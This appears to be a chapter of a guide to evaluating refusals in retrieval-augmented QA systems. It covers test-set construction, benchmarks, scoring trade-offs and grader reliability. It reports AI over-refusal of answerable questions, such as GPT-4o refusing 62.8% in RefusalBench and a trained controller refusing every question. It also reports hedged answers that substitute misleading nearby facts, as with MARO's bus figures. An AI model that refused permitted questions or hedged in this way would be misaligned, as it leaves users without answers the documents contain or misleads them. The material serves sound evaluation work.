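Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, found that a system's usual way of handling missing evidence can be to "hedge", which means acknowledging the gap but then supplying nearby or insufficient information. MARO uses five language-model agents to answer questions from 245 Korean regional policy reports, and the researchers sorted its replies into clean refusals, answers and hedges. When asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, MARO said that the material did not state the figure,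 then described the subsidies for ordinary city and rural buses in 2019 and 2020.

In three runs on ten unanswerable questions and 90 answerable ones, MARO never gave a clean refusal. It hedged on seven to nine of the unanswerable questions per run and answered the rest. A simple RAG system, instructed to use a set refusal sentence when the retrieved text lacked the answer, cleanly refused all ten in every run. But it also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable questions per run, and in about half of those cases the search had found at least one of the passages needed.

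Ten questions are too few for a precise rate. The researchers identified hedges with a rule based on certain phrases and the length of the reply, so a long refusal that explained the gap well could also count as a hedge. Nobody checked the boundary between hedges and answers by hand. One person, with help from a language model, analyzed the errors more closely and did find that MARO substituted a nearby fact for the missing one on four of the ten unanswerable questions.

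A system's apparent performance can depend on whether a hedge counts as a refusal. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) instructs graders to accept any response that says it cannot answer, but to reject one that guesses. A response that says it cannot answer but also guesses therefore meets the criteria for both acceptance and rejection.

Khoeurn and colleagues argue that a hedged answer citing another year's figure can mislead a policy reader as much as a confident wrong answer. Nearby facts can still help if the reader can tell that they don't answer the question. The good reply to the contractor mentioned the employees' four weeks, so the contractor could see what the search had found and that it didn't apply. MARO could have used its bus figures this way by explaining why they didn't answer the question: "I found no 2024 budget for the on-demand service. The reports give subsidies for ordinary buses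 in 2019 and 2020, but these cover a different service and can't be used as an estimate."

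## Building a test set with unanswerable questions

To measure how well a system refuses, its operator needs questions with known correct responses, including some that the documents cannot answer. Unrelated questions make a poor test. If someone asks the handbook system for the boiling point of lead, the search returns passages on parking or expenses, and even a weak model can identify them as irrelevant. The contractor's question is harder because the passage on employees' leave almost answers it.

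One way to get hard cases is to make them in matched pairs, like those in PFaithBench. The two cases in a pair share a question or a set of passages, but only one has sufficient context.

### Making a matched pair

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen and colleagues illustrate the methods with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" and two short passages, both of which are needed to answer it. One names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, and the other gives 1969 as his year of birth.

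| Method | Question | Passages | Context | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original case) | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director's name; year of birth | Sufficient | |
| Deletion | Same | Director's name | No year of birth | Fewer passages |
| Substitution | Same | Director's name; an award the film won in 2019 | No year of birth | A passage that doesn't fit with the others |
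| Question swap | *Where* was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director's name; year of birth | No birthplace | The wording of the question |

Deletion takes the least work, but if another passage also mentions 1969, the question is still answerable, and a system that answers it correctly will be marked wrong. In MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, the missing fact must therefore be absent from every passage in the context. *FaithRL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason from evidence, describes a further check in which a small model attempts each supposedly unanswerable question 32 times.

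Substitution keeps the number of passages the same. The replacement has to be close enough to the topic to mislead a model, as the award passage is, since a model might give its year, 2019, as the answer. But a closely related passage is also more likely to contain the missing fact. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used a keyword search to find related passages for 2,391 questions, then had both a language model and people check the results. It also put the passage containing the answer at a random position, so that its place in the list couldn't identify it.

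Swapping the question leaves the documents unchanged, which suits an operator who can't easily edit them. But whoever writes the new question must read all the passages to make sure none of them answers it.

With any of these methods, a model may be able to supply the missing fact from its training. Many models can probably give Bong's date of birth, and whether that answer counts as an error depends on the operator's rule about answering from memory. Invented facts avoid this problem. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, uses fictional information, and its human reviewers checked that models couldn't answer from memory and that the fiction didn't contradict real facts. A test set based on a company handbook needs less of this care because the handbook's contents are mostly private.

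### How a careless test reveals the label

If every sufficient case in a test has two passages and every insufficient case has one, a program could get a perfect score by counting passages without reading them.

Chen and colleagues audited six datasets for shortcuts like this. Each shortcut assigns every case a number, such as its passage count. They measured how often the sufficient case in a pair got the higher number, counting ties as half. A shortcut unrelated to sufficiency scores 0.5, and one that always gives the sufficient case the higher number scores 1.

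On SQuAD 2.0, the share of a question's words that also appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. Word overlap scored only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were the dataset's own, which paid workers wrote about the passage.

Substitution can leave a similar clue. For HotpotQA, another set of multi-hop questions, Chen and colleagues replaced a needed passage with one from a different question's material. They then calculated the share of the question's words that each passage contained, giving rare words more weight, and kept the lowest share in each set of passages. Used alone to identify the insufficient sets, this lowest share scored 0.941. The typical replacement had a weighted share of 4.6%, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced, so the set with the worst-matching passage was nearly always the insufficient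 one.

The table gives the scores for four shortcuts. The last two come from simple programs trained to guess the label from the question alone or the passages alone.

| Dataset | How the insufficient cases arise | Passage count | Lowest word overlap | Question only | Passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| Fresh Wikipedia | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.939 | 0.656 | 0.500 |
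| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.763 |
| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.759 |
| NeoQA | Deletion | 0.563 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| IIRC | Dataset's own labels | 0.891 | 0.248 | 0.691 | 0.839 |

Every dataset contains at least a slight clue to whether the retrieved text is sufficient. Scores far below 0.5 are also informative, because a program can reverse them. On IIRC, the sufficient case usually has the *lower* minimum overlap, probably because it has more passages and is therefore more likely to include a poor match. NeoQA, the cleanest dataset, uses invented news stories and pairs each question with many sets of between one and 120 articles, so the size of a set reveals little.

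The Fresh Wikipedia result suggests that an automatic check can make unanswerable questions easier to spot. Chen and colleagues had a language model write questions about new Wikipedia articles. The model made some of them unanswerable by replacing a name with one that a text search confirmed was absent from the passage. This check helps make the label correct, but it also guarantees that every question altered this way contains a name missing from its passage, which probably explains much of the 0.939. In three rounds, the researchers also discarded the questions whose labels were easiest to guess from their wording, but a program given only the text of the remaining questions still scored 0.656.

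Extra passages can hide some clues. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of each HotpotQA pair, the lowest-overlap score fell to 0.510, because one of the added passages was usually the worst match on both sides. But the program that saw only the passages still scored 0.743, so other differences remained.

These shortcuts do the most damage when someone trains a sufficiency check on pairs made the same way. The check can learn to match words or count passages, then fail on the results of real searches. A model not trained on these pairs can't learn their quirks, but it may still look better than it is if the insufficient cases are easy to recognise.

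### RefusalBench and its six kinds of defect

A missing fact is only one reason to refuse. Muhamed and colleagues presented RefusalBench at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The benchmark starts with answerable questions and introduces six kinds of defect.

The researchers chose 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a single Wikipedia passage. They chose only questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly, so if a model failed after they altered a question or passage, the alteration was the likely cause. They chose another 100 questions from GaRAGe, a RAG benchmark, and gave each one ten passages, at most five of them relevant.

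They then prepared 176 instructions for introducing defects, about ten for each combination of defect and intensity (low, medium or high). A low-intensity change leaves the question answerable, so the system should still answer, but it should refuse after a medium or high one. For missing information, a low-intensity change might remove the month from a date when the question asks only for the year. A medium one might replace a price with "an undisclosed sum", and a high one might pair a question about Brazil's exports with a passage on Italian Renaissance art. High-intensity defects are more obvious, and models refused these cases more often.

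The table shows the highest refusal accuracy among nine leading models for each defect. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable cases in which a model both refused and gave the right reason.

| Defect | Example | Best with one document | Best with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "What colour is the seal?" The text mentions a grey harbour seal and a red wax seal. | 47.1% | 75.9% |
| Contradiction | Is a toy safe for children under three? One sentence says yes and another says no. | 89.5% | 68.6% |
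| Missing information | How much did a purchase cost? The text gives no price. | 98.2% | 88.8% |
| False premise | Where is Jane Smith buried? The text says she is alive. | 74.4% | 77.7% |
| Wrong level of detail | What is the average salary? The text gives two of fifty salaries. | 31.1% | 8.7% |
| Opinion or prediction | Is a stock a good investment? The text gives only its price. | 73.8% | 42.3% |

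#### Checking the altered cases

Four models wrote the altered cases, and the same four checked every case, including their own. A case entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 single-document cases and 1,506 multi-document cases.

The checkers' approval rates differed widely. Amazon's Nova Pro approved at least 99% of the cases from every model, while Claude 4 Sonnet approved only 38.0% of the multi-document cases that Nova Pro wrote. Requiring all four models to approve each case prevents one lenient checker from letting almost everything through, but it can't catch a mistake that all four make.

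An expert in computational linguistics then reviewed 180 cases from each benchmark, all of which four models had already approved. The expert passed 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones, and failed cases that had the wrong intensity or read badly as well as those with wrong labels. Only one expert reviewed the cases, so the study couldn't measure how often experts would agree.

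#### What the models did

The experiments ran in June and July 2025, so the models date from 2024 and 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best on several documents, at 47.4%. The table separates refusing at all from refusing for the right reason.

| Model and test | Refused unanswerable cases | Refused them for the right reason | Refused answerable cases |
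|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, one document | 89.1% | 73.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one document | 89.9% | 62.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o, one document | 95.7% | 51.8% | 62.8% |
| o4-mini, one document | 78.5% | 52.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, several documents | 53.0% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, several documents | 70.3% | 47.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, several documents | 94.0% | 39.9% | 89.1% |
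| o4-mini, several documents | 52.1% | 26.2% | 32.9% |

Refusal accuracy is much stricter than counting refusals because the model must also give the correct code for its reason. GPT-4o refused nearly all the unanswerable single-document cases but chose the right code for only about half of them. Some of these mistakes matter little to a user. On average, the models tested gave the code for missing information in 81.9% of single-document cases with the wrong level of detail, but someone who asks for an average salary and is told that the information is missing has not been misled. The codes matter more when software uses them to decide what to do next, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

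Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to refuse more answerable ones. On single documents, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.78. GPT-4o, the most cautious model, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused 62.8% of the answerable ones.

That 62.8% is probably higher than GPT-4o's refusal rate on ordinary questions, because Muhamed and colleagues use low-intensity cases as their answerable ones, and each contains a small defect that a careful reader could resolve. In the multi-document test, the prompt also told models to look for linguistic problems before answering, which may have made refusals more likely. To measure over-refusal realistically, an operator should also include unaltered questions.

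When the needed information was missing, models answered 11.5% of cases with one document and 56.9% with several, averaged across models. This is the most worrying result for a system that searches a large collection. Bad test cases could explain only part of the 45-point rise. A fact removed from one passage may survive in another, but the expert rejected only 13.3% of the multi-document cases with missing information.

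### Generating unanswerable requests from a collection

RefusalBench alters existing questions, so it needs a set of answered questions to start from. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduced UAEval4RAG, which needs only the documents. A language model reads a passage and writes a request of a chosen type, and a second prompt checks that the request fits the type.

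The table lists its six types. The percentages show how often two models of the time responded acceptably to requests made from the Wikipedia articles behind TriviaQA.

| Type | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?", with no place named | 17% | 30% |
| False presupposition | When did Georgia's first Disney resort open? | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46% | 79% |
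| Modality-limited | Asking a text-only system for a photo | 32% | 88% |
| Safety-concerned | How to disable the seat-belt alarm in someone else's car | 58% | 76% |
| Out-of-database | A relevant question that the collection doesn't answer | 81% | 95% |

The contractor's question is out-of-database, the type that comes closest to testing refusal for lack of evidence. Safety-concerned requests should be refused for safety reasons, and a text-only system couldn't show photos even with more documents. A score averaged over all six types is therefore a poor measure of whether a system invents answers when its documents are insufficient.

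The low scores for underspecified requests are also hard to interpret because the grading instructions conflict. Peng and colleagues' written criteria allow an outright refusal, but an example in the grader's prompt marks "I don't know" as unacceptable because the system should have asked for clarification. Some of the failed responses may therefore have been refusals.

Out-of-database requests require a different method, because a passage can't show what the collection lacks. The program picks out key phrases from the collection, finds recent news on the same subjects and writes questions that can be answered from it. It then retrieves the six closest chunks from the original collection, has a model answer from them and compares that answer with the one in the news. If the two answers don't match, the program labels the question unanswerable.

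This check can miss an answer that is outside the six chunks, or the model can overlook one that is in them. Either mistake would make the test penalise a better system for finding the answer. Three of the authors reviewed 100 generated requests per dataset across the categories and judged that 92% fit their category, but they reviewed each request and its explanation rather than searching the entire collection for an answer.

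Peng and colleagues' results support testing on the operator's own documents. The same RAG system gave acceptable responses to 49.0% of the unanswerable requests made from TriviaQA's documents and 61.6% of those made from HotpotQA's. The combinations of search components that best balanced answering and refusing also differed between TriviaQA and MuSiQue.

### A checklist for an operator's own documents

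Before writing questions, the operator should decide whether the test covers the generator alone or the whole system. Thakur and colleagues point out that even if the collection answers a question, the search may not deliver the right passage to the model. When an employee asks about leave and the search misses the leave rule, the generator is right to refuse, but the system has still failed. To tell such cases apart, *RECTIFY* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing and repairing RAG systems, uses 30 short documents about fictional companies. The researchers wrote the documents themselves, so they knew exactly which ones answered each of the 84 answerable questions and which facts were missing for the other 16.

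An operator can get most of the same benefit with real documents by following these steps:

1. Start with questions that users ask. For each one the documents answer, record the answer and every passage needed to support it. Make sure the question doesn't give the answer away.
2. Write an unanswerable partner for each question by deletion, substitution or question swap. Use more than one method, so that no single shortcut works throughout. To test the whole system, remove the fact from a copy of the collection, including any duplicates, and rebuild the search index.
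3. Add real gaps, such as questions that staff couldn't answer from the documents. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that artificial defects may not capture how messy real sources are.
4. Search the whole collection for each supposedly missing fact, using different words and a different search tool from the system's own. Thakur and colleagues searched once with the question and once with the fact itself, because a page may state the fact in words that the question doesn't use.
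5. Spread the questions across the documents. Thakur and colleagues allowed at most two per chunk and ten per page, so a few pages couldn't dominate the result.
6. Look for giveaways. Compare the number of passages, their length and their word overlap with the question on the two sides of each pair, and shuffle the order of the passages. Then ask a model to guess the label from the question alone and from the passages alone. If it does much better than chance, rewrite the cases.
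7. Have two people who know the documents label each case without seeing the intended label. They should record whether the context answers all of the question, part of it or none of it, and point to the supporting text. Discard any case they can't agree on. Thakur and colleagues reviewed all their unanswerable questions by hand and dropped 21 malformed ones, including some about items that don't exist in the game.
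8. Write enough questions. Muhamed and colleagues give a formula for the number needed to measure a rate to within a margin ε, with a probability δ of missing that margin: n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of missing it, the formula gives 185 questions. A margin of 5 points takes 738. The unanswerable and answerable questions each need this many, because they measure different errors. The formula is conservative, but it assumes that the questions are independent, so ten questions about one page count for less than ten about different pages.
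9. Keep some questions private and replace them regularly. Once a developer has tuned a system on a fixed set of questions, its score may no longer reflect how it handles new ones, and adding more questions to the original sample would not have prevented this.

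## Scoring refusals and weighing over-refusal against wrong answers

A test set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions has five possible outcomes. On an answerable question, the system can answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse. On an unanswerable one, it can refuse, which is correct, or answer, which is a missed refusal. Here are the results of two invented systems on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

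| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 600 | 470 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 65 | 20 |
| Answerable, refused | 35 | 210 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 150 | 270 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 150 | 30 |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong here, even if it happens to be correct. It isn't obvious whether System A, which answers readily, is better than System B, which refuses more readily.

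### Four rates and what each one misses

| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | Answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions | 5% | 30% |
| Missed refusal rate | Unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions | 50% | 10% |
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 81.5% | 52% |
| Selective accuracy | Right answers ÷ questions answered | 73.6% | 90.4% |

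A bad system can get a perfect score on any one of these metrics. If it answers everything, its false refusal rate is zero and its coverage is 100%. If it refuses everything, its missed refusal rate is zero. If it answers only the question it is surest of, its selective accuracy will probably be 100%. Reporting the false and missed refusal rates together reveals whether a system answers everything or refuses everything, but neither rate counts wrong answers to answerable questions. A gave 65 of those and B gave 20.

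Coverage and selective accuracy also depend on the mix of questions. The ideal coverage on this test is 70%, so A's 81.5% is too high. If only 5% of the questions were unanswerable, A's selective accuracy would rise to 87.8% and B's to 95.2% without any change to either system. The false and missed refusal rates would stay the same, so they carry over better from a test to a live system.

Some researchers define over-refusal more narrowly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, counts a refusal as false only if the model answers the same question correctly when all the passages support the answer. This is a fair way to judge the model's caution because it doesn't penalise the model for declining questions it would have got wrong. But an operator also needs the ordinary over-refusal rate, because a weak model's refusal still leaves the user without an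 answer that the documents contain.

### The risk-coverage curve

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer and refuse when the score is below a minimum. Raising the minimum lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If the scores are informative, it also lowers risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible minimum.

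System A is one point on such a graph, with 81.5% coverage and 26.4% risk, and System B is another, with 52% coverage and 9.6% risk. The two points could lie on the same curve, in which case A and B might be one system with two settings. To find out, the operator could raise A's minimum until it gave only 520 answers, as B does. A would match B if this removed 165 of A's 215 wrong answers and 130 of its 600 right ones. If it removed more wrong answers and fewer right ones, A would be the better system and would only need a higher minimum.

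Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, which is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. That average includes impractical settings, such as refusing 95% of questions. An operator should look at the part of the curve near the coverage they need.

### How much a wrong answer costs

Choosing a point on the curve means deciding how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose the system earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −λ for a wrong one. Here λ is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves an employee ten minutes and a wrong one takes forty minutes to fix, λ is 4.

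An answer with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, and a refusal earns nothing. The system should therefore answer only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > λ / (1 + λ).

When λ is 1, the system should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 80% when λ is 4 and to 90% when λ is 9. When λ is 0, any chance of being right justifies a guess, and Kalai and colleagues found this incentive in most benchmarks. Under the context-only rule, p has to be the probability that the answer is both right and supported by the documents.

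The rule gives no penalty for refusing. If a refusal loses r points because it wastes the user's time, the threshold falls to (λ − r) / (1 + λ). With λ at 4 and r at 0.5, the system should answer when it is more than 70% likely to be right.

The same scoring can compare the two invented systems. A gave 600 right answers and 215 wrong ones, counting its answers to unanswerable questions as wrong, so it scores 600 − 215λ. B scores 470 − 50λ. B scores higher when 165λ > 130, or when λ is above about 0.79. An operator who considers a wrong answer as harmful as a right one is useful (λ = 1) should choose B.

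That conclusion depends on 30% of the questions being unanswerable, and the share of unanswerable questions is usually far higher in test sets than among the questions users ask. The table gives both systems' scores per 1,000 questions as that share changes and their error rates stay the same.

| λ | A, 30% unanswerable | B, 30% unanswerable | A, 5% unanswerable | B, 5% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
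| 0 | 600 | 470 | 814 | 638 |
| 1 | 385 | 420 | 701 | 606 |
| 4 | −260 | 270 | 361 | 509 |

When only 5% of questions are unanswerable, B is better only if λ is above about 2.2. B's main advantage is that it rarely answers those questions, but its 30% false refusal rate applies to the other 95%.

So the operator has to estimate the real share of unanswerable questions. The system's own refusal rate is a poor guide, since B would refuse 33% of questions when only 5% are unanswerable. The operator can get a better estimate by taking a random sample of users' questions and having someone who knows the documents check whether they contain the answers. If 10 out of 200 are unanswerable, the true share is probably between 2% and 9%, which puts the λ above which B wins between 1.8 and 2.6. That is precise enough for an operator who has set λ at 4 to choose B.

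A scoring rule can also lead a system to refuse almost everything. In *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nunepalli (2026) trained small controllers to decide, for each question, how many passages to retrieve and how strictly to prompt the generator, or whether to refuse without searching. The reward combined accuracy, cost, hallucinations and correct refusals. When the weights favoured low cost, one controller refused 95.5% of 200 test questions and another refused all of them.

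Nunepalli blames a reward that favored refusing too much, but this can't be the whole explanation, because both controllers scored far worse on that reward than a fixed setting that always retrieved two passages. The controllers were trained to copy whichever action scored best on each training question. The generator was right on only about a quarter of the questions, so refusing was probably the best action more often than any other, and the controllers learned to refuse every time. Tracking the false refusal rate during training would have revealed the problem.

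### Caution that gains little

*LIT-RAGBench*, the Japanese benchmark built on fictional information, reports over-refusal for 15 models from 2024 and 2025. It has 54 answerable questions and 60 that call for a refusal, each in Japanese and English. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at refusing, with 95.0% correct in Japanese and 96.7% in English. It also had the highest false refusal rate, at 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English, or 25.9% on average.

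GPT-5 was nearly as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at refusing unanswerable questions, scoring 90.0% and 93.3% in the two languages, but its false refusal rate averaged only 6.5%. Across both languages, Claude Sonnet 4 handled five more unanswerable questions correctly than GPT-5 and refused 21 more answerable ones. That is a poor tradeoff unless wrong answers are very harmful. However, the sample is so small that one question changes a model's false refusal rate in a language by almost two percentage points.

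A model can over-refuse without being cautious. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused 21.3% of the answerable questions and was also the worst of the 15 models at refusing the unanswerable ones. So the trade-off between the two errors in RefusalBench is only a tendency, and a model that reads poorly can make both errors. RefusalBench also found that models often refused when the system had split a large table into chunks and shuffled them, even though the context still contained the whole table. An operator can fix that kind of over-refusal by keeping tables together, without making the model less careful.

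### Over-refusal in commercial products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied the λ rule to three commercial RAG products. The researchers collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded all the pages to every product. They later found that 18 of the pages lacked the answer, and they kept those questions as a test of refusal. They ran the full set of questions through each product three times.

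| Product and model | Right, of all questions | Refused | Right, when it answered | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google File Search, Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI file search, GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

The products are almost equally accurate on the questions they answer, but they differ greatly in which questions they refuse. Google's product has the highest overall accuracy and answered nearly every question that its documents could not support. CustomGPT.ai refused most of those but, judging from the counts, also refused about 10% of the questions that the documents did answer, compared with about 2% for OpenAI's product. In 89% of CustomGPT.ai's false refusals, its search had returned no sources, so the generator was right to refuse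 and the search was mostly at fault.

CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, who disclose this and have released their data. Their product doesn't rank first. They also disclose that the other two products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai was not, because its platform doesn't accept an instruction with each request. The 18 unanswerable questions are too few to rank OpenAI's product against CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between those two and Google's product is far too large to be chance.

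The ranking depends on whether the product may answer from memory. Do Rosario and colleagues penalised every answer to the 18 questions, even correct ones, and 33 of the 53 answers Google's product gave to those questions were correct. The table compares their scores with scores recalculated from their counts to give credit for those correct answers. A score of 1 means that every answer was right.

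| Product | λ = 1, documents only | λ = 9, documents only | λ = 1, memory allowed | λ = 9, memory allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.757 | 0.929 | 0.777 |
| Google | 0.916 | 0.588 | 0.938 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.645 | 0.844 | 0.665 |

Under the context-only rule, OpenAI's product leads at both penalties (λ = 1 and λ = 9), and Google's falls to last place when λ is 9. If memory is allowed, Google's product leads when λ is 1 and still beats CustomGPT.ai when λ is 9. The questions were about public facts that the model had often learned in training. According to do Rosario and colleagues, answering every question about a company's private documents would probably produce invented answers, but they did not test this.

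Older evidence comes from legal research, where wrong answers can have serious consequences. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the replies by hand. They called a reply hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They called it incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or was correct but cited nothing. The last column gives the approximate share of hallucinated replies after excluding the incomplete ones.

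| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar rates of hallucination per question, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low because it gave far fewer complete replies. Nearly half of those replies were hallucinated, so a lawyer using it would have received less help and had more reason to doubt it.

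The 62% includes correct replies without citations and probably some justified refusals, so it is not a false refusal rate. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, and those articles may not have contained the answers. To measure over-refusal, Magesh and colleagues would have needed to know what each collection contained, which the companies don't make public.

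### Figures for current frontier models

Most published figures for the newest models measure guessing from memory, not refusal when retrieved text is insufficient. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business without supplying any passages. It reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
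- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with λ set to 1.

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

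Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 differ in the same way as Systems B and A. Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore answered more questions correctly, but Carbon scores higher when λ is above about 0.5. If λ were 4, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable about −20.

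A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing little. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it probably declined nearly every question. The top net score at the time was 44, achieved by GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic describes a similar trade-off between two of its own models. On factual questions without retrieved passages, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

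None of these results shows how the models behave in a RAG system. As Gemma's results showed, a model that holds back when it has no passages may still guess when it has insufficient ones. Two other tests come closer to RAG:

- Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard that checks whether models' summaries agree with the documents supplied. It counts hallucinations only in the documents that a model did summarise, so a low rate means little without the share of documents it summarised.
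- *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. The model fails if it invents the missing content. This is easier than the contractor's question, because no closely related passage is there to mislead it.

### How graders recognise a refusal

All these figures depend on how a person or program decides which replies are refusals. The simplest method is to make the system state its decision in a fixed form. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) requires each model to put one final decision in a box, which a simple program reads. When the researchers checked 100 outputs by hand, the program had read every decision correctly. But users don't see replies in this form, and the requirement may make a model more likely to consider refusing.

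When replies are in ordinary prose, most researchers use a second language model to judge whether each one is an abstention, and the judge's instructions determine what counts. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes a judge prompt that says a reply is not an abstention if it gives an answer "without any disclaimers". A judge following this prompt could count a hedged answer as an abstention, which would make systems that hedge look more careful than they are.

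The judge may also see the expected result. The prompt from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, includes a label for whether the model should have abstained (reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD*, 2026). The label helps the judge score vague replies, but it could also lead the judge to find an abstention because it expects one.

Researchers who compared judges with people found agreement of between 84% and 98%:

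- In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the judge and a person agreed on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge saw an abstention and the person did not.
- In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), they agreed on 89% of 200 replies. The judge sometimes took a direct answer for an abstention, and it missed some replies that rejected the question's premise with a plain "no".
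- In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), the judge matched the human labels on 96.33% of 300 replies.
- In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests AI agents, the judge was wrong on 4 of 200 responses, and each time it saw an abstention that people did not. It had earlier failed to recognise partial abstention, so the researchers revised its instructions.

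The judge in *Over-Searching* is biased toward counting answers as abstentions. Although the paper calls this bias conservative, it makes a system look better on unanswerable questions, because each answer miscounted as an abstention lowers the missed refusal rate.

The opposite mistake, counting a refusal as an answer, hurts cautious systems most because they refuse more often. If a judge made this mistake on 5% of refusals, System B's missed refusal rate on the 300 unanswerable questions would rise from 10% to 14.5%, and System A's from 50% to 52.5%. The effect is worse when refusal detection fails completely. While preparing their study, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their refusal detector had stopped working without warning and that its fallback would have marked every refusal as a wrong answer. With λ at 4, that would have lowered CustomGPT.ai's score by about 0.44 points, more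 than half of its total.

Human annotators don't always agree either. When a fourth annotator relabelled 48 of the legal replies without seeing the original labels, the two sets matched in 85.4% of cases. Judging whether a refusal gives the right reason requires even finer categories. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests models that search in several steps, sorts refusals by whether the model identified the real gap, gave no specific reason, gave a wrong reason, or gave up on a part of the question that it could have answered.

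An operator who uses a judge should check its labels by hand on two random samples, one of replies labeled as refusals and one of replies labeled as answers. If the system rarely refuses, a single mixed sample would contain too few refusals to show how often the judge mislabels them.

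## Instructing the model to refuse

The easiest way to get more refusals is to ask for them in the prompt. This needs no training or second model, and an operator can change the wording in minutes. It works well when the retrieved passages plainly lack the answer, but much less well when they nearly contain it or when one of them is wrong.

### Building the prompt

The table builds a prompt for the handbook system one line at a time.

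| Line | Possible wording | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sources | "Answer only from the handbook passages below." | Giving contractors "two weeks" from memory |
| Quotations | "First copy, word for word, the sentences that bear on the question." | Answering from a general impression of the passages |
| Sufficiency | "Then decide whether those sentences answer the question as asked. You may combine facts from different passages, but do not guess beyond them." | Giving contractors the employees' four weeks |
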